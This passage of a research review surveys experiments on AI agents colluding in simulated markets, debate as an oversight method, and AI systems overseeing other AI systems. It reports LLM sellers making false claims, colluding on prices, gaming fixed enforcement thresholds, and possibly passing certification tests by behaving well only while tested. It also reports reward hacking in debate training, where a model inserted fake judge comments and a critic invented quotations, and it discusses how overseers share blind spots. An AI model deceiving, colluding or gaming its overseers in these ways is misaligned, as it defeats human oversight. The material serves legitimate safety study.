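The trained models were also less honest on most measures, although they were instructed to stay truthful. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone although the product description did not mention the material. The share of social media posts with disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent with Qwen but fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent with Llama. The share of election statements with disinformation rose with both models, from 5.7 to 7.2 per cent with Qwen and from 5.1 to 6.4 per cent with Llama.

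The effect on sales pitches is much less certain. El and Zou report in their summary that a 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. Deceptive pitches rose from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent of Llama's total, or about three more among 1,024. When GPT-4o checked the original model's pitches three times, its results ranged from 1.76 to 2.54 per cent, so variation in grading could easily account for a difference of this size. The summary also combines results from two training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3 points increased deception by only 5.7 per cent. The summary's election figures likewise combine one model's gain in votes with the other's increase in disinformation.

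El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar facts instead of detailed personalities. On average, the models gained at least as much popularity as before, but the effects on honesty were mixed. Misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric again increased. Election disinformation did not change on average, and social media disinformation rose in only one of four cases. Populist rhetoric isn't necessarily false, so its increase is weaker evidence of dishonesty than an increase in false claims would be.

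The experiment compared trained models with the same models before training, so it can't separate the effect of competition from the effect of training on whatever pleases an audience. A seller with no competitors might exaggerate just as much if it were trained on its customers' reactions. The results therefore don't establish that competition itself makes AI systems dishonest.

The simulated customers also had little chance to catch a lie, because they saw two pitches but not the product description, and neither seller could point out the other's false claims. The doctor in the mathematical model is much better protected, because she knows how each adviser behaves and can question one about another's answer. El and Zou suggest that real customers with outside knowledge might punish false claims and so reduce the problem.

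### Rules without penalties

The simplest way to restrain AI sellers is to tell them not to collude. This worked with GPT-5.4 in the pricing game. When instructed to avoid collusion, it charged $1.474 on average, almost exactly the equilibrium price.

The same instruction backfired with the small DeepSeek model. Its average price rose from $1.67 to $1.90, while its profit gain fell from 0.44 to 0.19. Adding Wikipedia's description of how cartels work raised the price to $2.07, more than a monopolist would charge, and eliminated nearly all the profit gain. The researchers concluded that the longer instructions had made the model less rational. Customers were worse off, but the price increases look more like mistakes than deliberate disobedience.

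In the Cournot experiment, *Institutional AI* compared markets without rules, markets where each agent's instructions banned collusion, and markets where a program enforced the rules with penalties. It ran 90 trials of each kind. The table shows the average collusion scores, on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (severe).

| The two firms | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
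| Both GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Both Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |

The written ban made little difference overall. It seemed to help with Grok-4 Fast, but GPT-5 Mini divided the market more often when told not to. Unlike these models, GPT-5.4 obeyed a ban, possibly because it is more capable. Another possible reason is that collusion is harder to recognise in the Cournot market, where a firm has an ordinary business reason to concentrate on the good it makes more cheaply. No experiment has tested the same models in both games, so the cause remains unclear.

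### Telling agents that someone is watching

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* also tested whether the small DeepSeek model would collude less if it believed the government was monitoring it. Some agents read that the government was monitoring their behaviour, some their thoughts, and some both. The table shows the profit gain with each announcement. The hint in the second row said that cooperating with a competitor is often important for maximizing profit.

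| Instruction | No announcement | Behaviour monitored | Thoughts monitored | Both monitored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Maximise profit, with a hint to cooperate | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Maximise profit by colluding | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

Among agents given the ordinary instruction, announcing that the government was monitoring behaviour reduced the profit gain from 0.44 to 0.28. The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. The announcements had little effect on agents ordered to collude.

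The strangest result was that agents given only a hint to cooperate nearly doubled their profit gain, from 0.32 to 0.62, when they read that the government was monitoring their thoughts. The two confidence intervals do not overlap, but this was one of nine comparisons, and the researchers had no testable explanation. The announcement might have made collusion more prominent in the agents' reasoning or confused a small model, as the longer ban seemed to.

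These results leave open whether monitoring can deter AI agents. The announcement mentioned no penalty, and the agents could see from their own records that nothing happened to them when prices were high. In the deterrence model, monitoring without a penalty gives an agent no reason to change its behaviour.

### Fines and suspensions

In an earlier experiment with penalties, Chica and colleagues (2024) used Q-learning programs to set prices for competing platforms, which need to attract two groups of users, such as buyers and sellers. As Idowu and colleagues describe it, the programs reliably learned to collude. The researchers then added a penalty for pricing above the market average. Collusion fell sharply as the penalty grew and nearly disappeared when it was large.

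Those programs learned their behaviour while the penalty was in force. A language model has usually finished training before it enters a market, so it has to infer from its instructions and results that collusion is no longer profitable. The Cournot experiment tested whether a language model would make that inference.

In the markets with enforced rules, a simple program checked the public production figures for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating production of a good. The first sanction was a warning, followed by fines of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of the firm's profit for the round, with a minimum of $200, and finally suspension from the market for several rounds. Firms could earn relief by competing again. Before each decision, both firms received a notice with their status, the possible penalties and advice on how to recover.

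These rules reduced the average collusion score from 3.1 to 1.8. Severe collusion occurred in 5.6 per cent of runs, compared with 50 per cent without rules and 44 per cent with the written ban. The score fell for all six combinations of models, which would happen by chance about 3 per cent of the time.

The fines were large compared with the gains from collusion. Since fined firms keep those gains, a fine deters collusion only if its probability is at least the gain divided by the fine. With the costs and prices from Lin and colleagues' example, dividing the market earns each firm an extra 356 a round, on a total profit of 1,800. A fine of 35 per cent of profit would be 630, which would deter a firm that expected to pay it at least 57 per cent of the time. A fine of 100 per cent would need a probability of only 20 per cent.

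The threat of a fine alone did not usually stop the agents from doing things that the program treated as collusion. The program acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing a total of 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. The first sanction came in about the fifth round on average.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the penalties. The researchers chose the fines and other settings through pilot runs, and firms received regular personalised notices on how to return to good standing, whereas the written ban was a fixed text. A fairer comparison would include markets with the same notices but no fines.

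Another problem is that the researchers judged success by nearly the same measures that the program used to detect collusion. A firm could avoid fines by making more of its rival's good without necessarily competing on price. Total profits fell by 16 per cent, but that figure includes the fines, so customers may have gained much less than the collusion scores suggest. *Institutional AI* acknowledges that firms might learn to game fixed thresholds.

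Fines had much less effect in the pricing game, where the researchers used another copy of the DeepSeek model as a "warden". With two sellers and the ordinary instruction, the profit gain fell only from 0.44 to 0.39. With three sellers, it rose from 0.15 to 0.31, but the uncertainty is large enough that this could be chance.

The size of the fines probably explains much of the difference. The warden was told to keep prices low but to fine the firms as little as possible, and its fines averaged about 4 per cent of profits in the two-seller market. Before the warden arrived, the two sellers were earning about $27 each a round, or $5 more than in equilibrium. A fine of about $1 would leave them most of that gain. The warden was also a small language model using its own judgment, while the Cournot program applied fixed rules, so the firms may have found its fines harder to connect with what they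 had done.

The most effective intervention on the small model was to adjust its internal activity. The researchers compared this activity in rounds that led to more collusion with that in rounds that led to less, and used the difference to adjust the model as it reasoned. A strong adjustment towards competition brought the price down to $1.49 and the profit gain to 0.01. This is closer to conventional alignment than to institutional design, since it changes the agent itself instead of its incentives. It was less reliable when they adjusted only some of the sellers. The size of the adjustment still had a clear effect on profits when they adjusted one seller out of two, but not when they adjusted one out of three.

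### From small markets to advanced systems

The researchers told the agents in the pricing and Cournot experiments to maximise their firms' profits, so an agent that colluded was mostly following its instructions, and the collusion harmed the public. Drexler and Yudkowsky were arguing about a different situation, in which AI systems have their own goals and conceal misconduct from the people they work for. The experiments are still relevant because they suggest that agents with competing tasks can reach an outcome that suits them both without communicating or making an agreement. They offer less evidence about whether an AI system would keep quiet about another's sabotage.

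Critics might also object that real markets have changing costs, new competitors and regulators. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* replies that simple simulations probably underestimate collusion, because real markets have stable features, such as seasonal demand, that help firms coordinate. This reply is only partly convincing, because two simulated sellers who see each other's prices for 300 rounds already have several of the conditions that favour collusion.

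The enforcement experiments similarly favoured the overseer. The agents could choose quantities but could not alter the program that monitored them, bribe it or send each other private messages. *Institutional AI* recommends further tests with at least three firms and open communication between them. Its results are good evidence that current language models respond to large penalties when detection is automatic, but they do not show that the same rules would restrain agents able to attack the enforcement system.

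It is also unclear whether more capable models would collude more. In the experiments by Fish and colleagues, weaker models had more trouble reaching high prices, which suggests that collusion takes some skill. But GPT-5.4 kept closer to the competitive price than the small DeepSeek model and obeyed the ban on collusion. Greater ability may help a model both find a profitable arrangement and follow an instruction to avoid it. Such obedience would do little to prevent collusion if the firm using the model wanted it to collude.

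*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes that firms should be allowed to use AI agents to make market decisions only after the agents pass tests in simulated markets. An agent would pass or fail based on the prices and profits it achieved against a variety of opponents, and changing its instructions afterwards would void the certificate. The paper acknowledges that an agent might recognise the test, price competitively until it passed and then go back to colluding.

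## Experiments and theory on AI systems that argue before a judge

In El and Zou's sales experiment, neither seller could answer the other's false claims. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, in which each side can answer the other, as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge alone.

### From a holiday to a passport

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two AI systems, Alice and Bob, answering the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would probably choose it. Alice then objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing to add that would change the judge's mind. The judge then picks a winner.

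By this point the dispute is about how quickly a passport office works, which the judge can look up. Nobody has listed the attractions of both places, but Irving and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter if both sides play well, because Alice would have used a better objection to Bali if she had one. She also can't switch to Hawaii halfway through, since that would concede that Bali beats Alaska. They compare the judge to a novice at the board game Go, who can't evaluate an expert's move but can count the score when two experts have finished playing.

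Debate training rewards each system only for winning, not for honesty, and one side's gain is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues hope honest debaters will win anyway, because "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend every part of a false story against an equally able opponent, who needs to expose only one part. If the researchers are right, both sides should tell the truth in every Nash equilibrium, but they say only experiments can settle whether this holds in a given setting. Because only the winner is rewarded, debaters also have no shared gain like the one that tempts sellers to fix prices, although debaters with goals beyond the debate might still collude.

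### How much a limited judge could settle

Irving and colleagues also proved a theorem about a judge who can do only quick checks. A single adviser lets this judge settle questions whose answers are easy to check once supplied, as with a completed sudoku. Two debaters who play perfectly let the judge settle any question in a class called PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe PSPACE is far larger than the set of questions the judge can settle with one adviser.

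Suppose Alice gives a figure for how many prime numbers there are below a billion. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to her total. If the total is false, at least one of these counts is false. Bob picks the half whose count he says is wrong, Alice divides that half again, and after about 30 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check some additions and whether that number is prime. Doubling the range would add just one round.

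The judge doesn't need to read most of the debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues calculated how many bits a judge must inspect in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026). By their formula, about 23 bits are enough for any yes-or-no question that a circuit of a million logic gates could answer.

These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never gets a simple check wrong. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and do not expect real AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

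### Flaws that neither side can find

Bob wins the argument about prime numbers because he can tell which half is wrong. A real system might know that a conclusion is false without being able to find the mistake. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) notes that such arguments arose naturally in experiments Barnes described in 2020.

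Suppose adviser A gives a doctor a 100-step argument that a drug is safe, and every step has to be true for the argument to hold. One step is false, but neither adviser knows which. Adviser B is sure that the conclusion is wrong but has to choose one step for the doctor to check. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that an opponent in this position can do no better than guess. B has a 1 per cent chance of exposing the error, and otherwise the doctor finds a sound step and sides with A. The doctor can't reject arguments just for being long, because an honest one might look the same.

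An earlier design called doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making debaters write out their whole argument in a form that people can check. For a computer program, this would mean explaining why every part of the code works. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider that a significant sacrifice, because debate was supposed to make that work unnecessary.

Their own design, prover-estimator debate, no longer requires the critic to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, says how probable he thinks each one is. Alice must then pick one of his probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low. They divide and debate that smaller claim in the same way, and repeat this until they reach a claim the judge can check. If neither of them can find the flaw, Bob wins, because Alice can't show that any of his estimates is wrong.

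In the drug example, Bob could give each of the 100 steps a 99 per cent probability of being true. That is the correct probability for someone who knows that exactly one step is false but not which one. Alice knows no more than that, so she can't give a better one.

Bob could use the same figures against a true conclusion that depends on 100 uncertain steps. To guarantee that an honest prover wins, Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that she can find a "stable" argument, in which small changes to the probabilities of the smaller claims have little effect on the main claim. For example, suppose the conclusion that the drug is safe holds if at least 80 of 100 tests are sound. If each test is 99 per cent likely to be sound, the chance that more than 20 are unsound is below 5 per cent, even if their errors are linked, so Bob could not defeat the argument by raising a small doubt about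 each test.

When Alice has no stable argument, the method rejects her claim even if it is true. But an honest Bob still wins on average against a false claim, without needing much more computing power than Alice. The method's practical value depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, which the proof doesn't address. An early version of the proof defined stability incorrectly, which made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers who are now co-authors of the paper found and fixed the error.

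### Judges who lack a text

The first experiment on debate used pictures instead of language. A program had to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels, and two competing systems chose which pixels to reveal. Irving and colleagues found that debate raised the program's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent with six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent with four.

Most early trials with language withheld information from the judge. The debaters could read a long passage, while the judge saw only the question, the debaters' arguments and short quotations checked against the text. Researchers often compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong in half the cases. Consultancy is an easy control to beat, because a judge who believes the adviser 90 per cent of the time, whether or not the adviser is right, will be correct only half the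 time.

In the earliest trials, one or two rounds of argument between people did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters were skilled humans, but not when they were copies of GPT-4. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) found that debates between strong language models did help weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

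Julian Michael pointed out in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that the AI judge behind some of this evidence had believed the single adviser about 90 per cent of the time, so the single-adviser setup had little chance of doing well. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) repeated the comparison with a better-calibrated judge. Training models to win debates again made the judge more accurate, while training a single adviser to persuade did not.

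These trials don't show that debate helps a judge who has all the information but can't understand it, such as a doctor who has the whole medical literature but can't tell which adviser has interpreted it correctly. A judge can trust a checked quotation without much expertise. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that part of the gain comes from finding evidence.

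### Judges who are less able

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, had weaker language models judge stronger ones on tasks including mathematics, coding and logic. Debate beat consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, on every task when the adviser was randomly assigned a right or wrong answer. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

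Elasky and colleagues used a fairer form of consultancy, in which a model defends its own answer, so it never has to argue for something it would reject. In their form of debate, a critic also says whether it agrees. The judge sees the whole problem and decides whether the answer is correct. The table shows how often each model could solve the problems alone, and how much the critic improved the judge's score. The score gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

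| Task | Debaters (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 1.4 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 points |
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 14.0 points |
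| Grid puzzles | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 15.7 points |

The two small differences could easily be due to chance. The first Qwen pair's gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt but remained significant. Where debate helped, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct answers about as often as before.

Elasky and colleagues think debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and failed in the other two. This explanation is plausible but needs more testing, because it rests on only five pairings. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so most of the benefit came from a single independent critique.

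A very weak judge may find a cooperative discussion easier to follow than a debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a format in which two AI advisers try to resolve their disagreement step by step. With the weakest judges, the cooperative format did 6.3 per cent better on average. With the two stronger groups of judges, it did 3.7 and 2.8 per cent worse. The comparison used one pair of advisers and doesn't show what would happen if they had a reason to agree on something false.

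A weak AI judge is an imperfect substitute for a person overseeing a superhuman system. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that such a judge may not follow arguments well enough to give useful feedback, and that the gap between two language models may differ from the gap between humans and superhuman AI. Elasky and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared four oversight games. Debate did best at a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system, but all four games worked less often as the system became stronger.

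### People as judges

Two recent trials asked people to judge claims that many of them already had mistaken beliefs about. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 judged factual claims about the disease. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent after a debate, but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent after consultancy.

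In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the human judges began with a false belief about the general topic. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate, while consultancy made no significant difference (51.3 per cent before and 48.8 after).

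The improvement is encouraging, but judges who saw a debate still did only moderately well, since guessing would have been right half the time. They scored about 9 points higher than judges who saw a single adviser, a gap that could be chance with roughly 100 people in each of the experiment's five parts. Combining judgments seemed to help. When groups voted after the debate, with more weight for confident members, their accuracy reached 65.3 per cent.

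Debate had mixed effects on AI judges in the same study. When the researchers gave the judges no starting beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9, which could be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3 to 47.5. Adding AI judges did not reliably help. When panels of identical models discussed a case, members of a correct minority switched sides more often than members of a mistaken minority did. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern, which was clear with seven judges but could have been chance with three.

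Persuasive tricks also work on people who have heard the other side. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used manipulative tactics such as unnecessary jargon, extra length or faulty logic. This moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (plausible range 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side accused the real culprit.

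The researchers kept only manipulated debates that swayed at least one AI judge, so a typical attempt at manipulation might have less effect. They also let only one side use the tricks. If both sides learned them in training, the effects might partly cancel out, but the judge would then be choosing between two manipulative arguments. The finding weakens the claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, because an honest debater can become less likely to win without making a worse case.

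### Training by debate

Most of these trials tested debate between models that had already been trained. Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, which is a harder test because the models have many chances to find the judge's weaknesses. A model can then earn rewards by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of arguing well, which researchers call reward hacking.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model judging whether its answers were right. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, a critic trained at the same time tried to convince the judge that the solution was wrong. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results, except in one run that showed how well the model could do with perfect grading.

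Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with a critic and 72.6 per cent without one. Perfect grading gave 77.3 per cent, so the critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between having no critic and perfect grading. The larger benefit came later in training. Without a critic, the judge's decisions became less reliable and the model's accuracy fell, because the model had learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge or another participant. It did this in almost every solution by 60 per cent of the way through training. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the model stayed accurate. This matters because developers who lack correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

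The critic also learned to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, it wrote long critiques and soon won almost every debate, so the researchers limited its critiques to between 50 and 150 words. They think some hacking of this kind is probably the normal result of debate training unless developers restrict the players. When they made the judge weaker, the critic invented quotations and made false accusations. Letting the first model reply helped the judge, although the reply used capital letters and accusatory language as well as mathematics. Kenton and colleagues also report that Wells and colleagues, in a similar experiment in 2026, found that the solutions were better but that the critic increasingly won with spurious objections.

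Rewards had more influence than instructions. The researchers told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward when the judge rejected them, and it learned to quibble with almost everything. Models told to give wrong answers learned to give correct ones, because those were easier to defend. This is some evidence that a system's incentives can matter more than its initial aims. But an instruction in a prompt is a weak form of misalignment, and the researchers did not test goals acquired in earlier training.

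Another of their experiments suggests a limit to what a critic can achieve. They gave the critic the correct verdicts during training and rewarded it for persuading the judge of them. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones quite well when that was its only task, but improved slowly at convincing the judge. Mathematics is also an unusually favourable subject, since each problem has one correct answer. Kenton and colleagues expect that judges may find it much harder to separate sound arguments from merely plausible ones when a question involves values or has no clear answer.

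### What else a safety case would need

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, outlined how such an argument might rely on debate. A good debating method would be only part of the safety case.

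First, debaters must be able to win only by being honest, so the judge's verdicts must be accurate enough and dishonest debaters must be unable to win with obfuscated arguments. According to the sketch, it is still unclear whether debate works when the debaters have limited computing power, as all real ones do.

Training must then produce systems that play close to the honest equilibrium. Elasky and colleagues' assumptions for the sketch include that training converges and that it explores enough different strategies, since a system can't learn from rewards for something it never does. The training goal also matters. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows that there is no useful guarantee if each debater merely minimises its worst-case losses. In the worst case the responding debater loses every round whatever it does, so all its strategies count as equally good. In one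 example, the method makes many mistakes with this goal but few when debaters minimise regret, or how much worse they did than they could have done.

The system also has to stay honest once people are using it, when there may be no judge watching, and the setting has to tolerate some errors. The sketch concentrates on "low-stakes" alignment, where a few bad actions can't cause extreme harm, although it discusses how to go further. For example, a system that gives dishonest advice on one in 1,000 prescriptions might be acceptable if doctors can notice and correct the results, but that rate would be unacceptable if the system could permanently disable the hospital's checks with one command.

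*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters can follow the rules and tell the truth and still reveal information they should have kept private. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally for focusing on justifying a system after developers have built it. In industries where failures can kill people, engineers instead use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards.

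## Experiments in which AI systems oversee other AI systems

A debate judge has help from a critic with a reason to expose mistakes, but the hospital's checking system in the original example works alone. It must be capable enough to notice slanted advice, have different blind spots from the advisers, and report what it finds. Researchers have tested current AI systems on all three requirements.

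### Overseers weaker than the systems they check

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often oversight works when the overseer is less capable than the system it watches. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer's rating in a game is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

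With equal ratings, each side wins half the time. An overseer 200 points behind wins about 24 per cent of the time, and one 400 points behind about 9 per cent.

Each model had a general rating from the Chatbot Arena leaderboard and two ratings for each game, one as the overseer and one as the overseer's opponent. The researchers fitted curves to see how much general ability helped in each role. The table gives their estimates for an overseer whose general rating is 400 points below its opponent's.

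| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate leads the other games mostly because a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time, while a player who acted at random in the other games would almost never win.

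The results are more encouraging if overseers stay close in capability to the models they oversee. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better overseers but no better at defeating overseers. In Mafia, they improved in both roles, but faster as overseers. If the capability gap is small enough, oversight in these three games should therefore get easier as models improve. In Backdoor Code, by contrast, stronger models gained more as attackers than as reviewers, but only because more of their altered programs worked, not because the working ones were harder to spot.

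It is hard to know whether these estimates are too high or too low for real oversight. The models misbehaved because the researchers told them to, and describing an escape in a role-play is much easier than carrying one out. The hidden functions were also often obvious to humans. On the other hand, none of the overseers had any reason to side with the system they were watching.

### Chains of overseers

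Developers might divide a large capability gap into smaller ones. A trusted system checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still, and so on. Every check has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain works is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent because catching misconduct is easier than hiding it, and each extra point of general ability adds a point of skill in either role. An overseer checking a system 400 points more capable than itself then succeeds half the time. With one intermediate system halfway between them, each check succeeds about 76 per cent of the time and the whole chain about 58 per cent. With two intermediate systems, the chain's success rate falls to 56 per cent. If the overseer has no advantage, a direct check succeeds 9 per cent of the time and a chain with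 one intermediate system only 6 per cent.

A chain can therefore improve oversight when the game already favours the overseer, but it makes oversight worse when the game favours the system being watched. Engels and colleagues found the same in their simulations, where a single check was best in every game of the second kind. The success rates in the table already assume the best number of steps.

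The arithmetic also treats the steps as independent and assumes that any system that passes its check can be trusted to oversee the next. If a misaligned system got through, it would run the next check. Developers would also have to succeed with every new generation of models. With a 95 per cent chance of success each time, the chance of succeeding every time falls below one-half after 14 generations.

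### Overseers that make the same mistakes

A hospital that does not fully trust one overseer might use three. Suppose each misses 20 per cent of violations. If their errors are independent, all three will miss only 0.8 per cent of violations (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), but if they all miss the same ones, the second and third overseers add nothing and 20 per cent still go undetected.

Partly shared errors can be nearly as bad. Suppose no current model can recognise 10 per cent of violations, and each overseer independently misses one in nine of the rest. Each overseer then misses 20 per cent of all violations. Three overseers together miss about 10.1 per cent, and adding more of the same kind could not reduce this below 10 per cent.

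Real panels of AI judges show this pattern. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged about 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. A standard formula converts k judges, whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

The correlation (ρ) among the nine judges was 0.39, so they were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be equivalent to only 1/ρ, or about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a somewhat better result for another panel, whose ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones.

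The obvious remedy is to use models from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how much this helps, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on the Helm leaderboard (71 models), compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard (349 models), the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

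After accounting for accuracy, pairs of models from the same company agreed only 2.2 percentage points more often on Helm. On Hugging Face, sharing a company added 6.6 points and sharing a basic design added 7.6. Choosing models that share neither should therefore reduce the overlap but still leave it far above chance. Accuracy had a larger effect on Helm, where, by the paper's estimates, two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average would agree about 13 points more often.

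Matching wrong answers are weaker evidence than joint misses. Some wrong options are more tempting, so two people who had never met would often choose the same one. The measure also ignores how often both models are wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that comes closer to what an overseer's employer needs to know. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given how accurate each one is:

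(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The score is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always agree. Suppose two overseers answer yes-or-no questions and each is right 90 per cent of the time. If they were independent, they would both be right on 81 per cent of questions and both wrong on 1 per cent, so they would agree on 82 per cent by chance. If they actually agree on 91 per cent, the score is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. They would then both be wrong on 5.5 per cent of questions instead of 1 per cent. The full version also uses the probability that each model assigns to each answer.

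Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and using a different type of network did not seem to be enough to avoid it. If the trend continues, a second overseer's opinion will become less useful as individual overseers improve.

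*Agreement Overstates Evidence* also found that changing the model family, the style of the instructions or the random starting point of training did not eliminate shared errors. The model family made a clear difference on one dataset, but the ten judges there were still equivalent to only 3.36 independent ones.

All these results concern errors of judgment. Collina and colleagues calculate that the goals of many imperfect models would surround the user's goals. That calculation depends on errors in the models' goals, which might be more or less varied than their errors of judgment. But models that learn from similar data and converge on the same wrong answers seem unlikely to have goals that err independently.

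Human spot checks could reveal violations that every model misses, if people can recognise them. None of these four studies measured how many violations such checks would catch. Someone who rechecks a random 5 per cent of approved cases can find at most about 5 per cent of the violations that got through. That may be enough to show that the overseers share a blind spot, but most of the violations would still go unnoticed.

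### Judges that favour models like themselves

An AI judge can appear to favour related models because it shares their errors. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company or family, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

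Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark the free-text answers of 39 models to difficult questions. Models whose mistakes resembled the judge's tended to get higher marks, with an average correlation of 0.84. Better models also tended to resemble the judges more, which explains some of the correlation. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71 per cent correct and a larger Llama model 67 per cent, although they had scored 41 and 51 per cent respectively on the multiple-choice version of the test. The study did not establish that similarity caused the higher marks, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also changing its ability.

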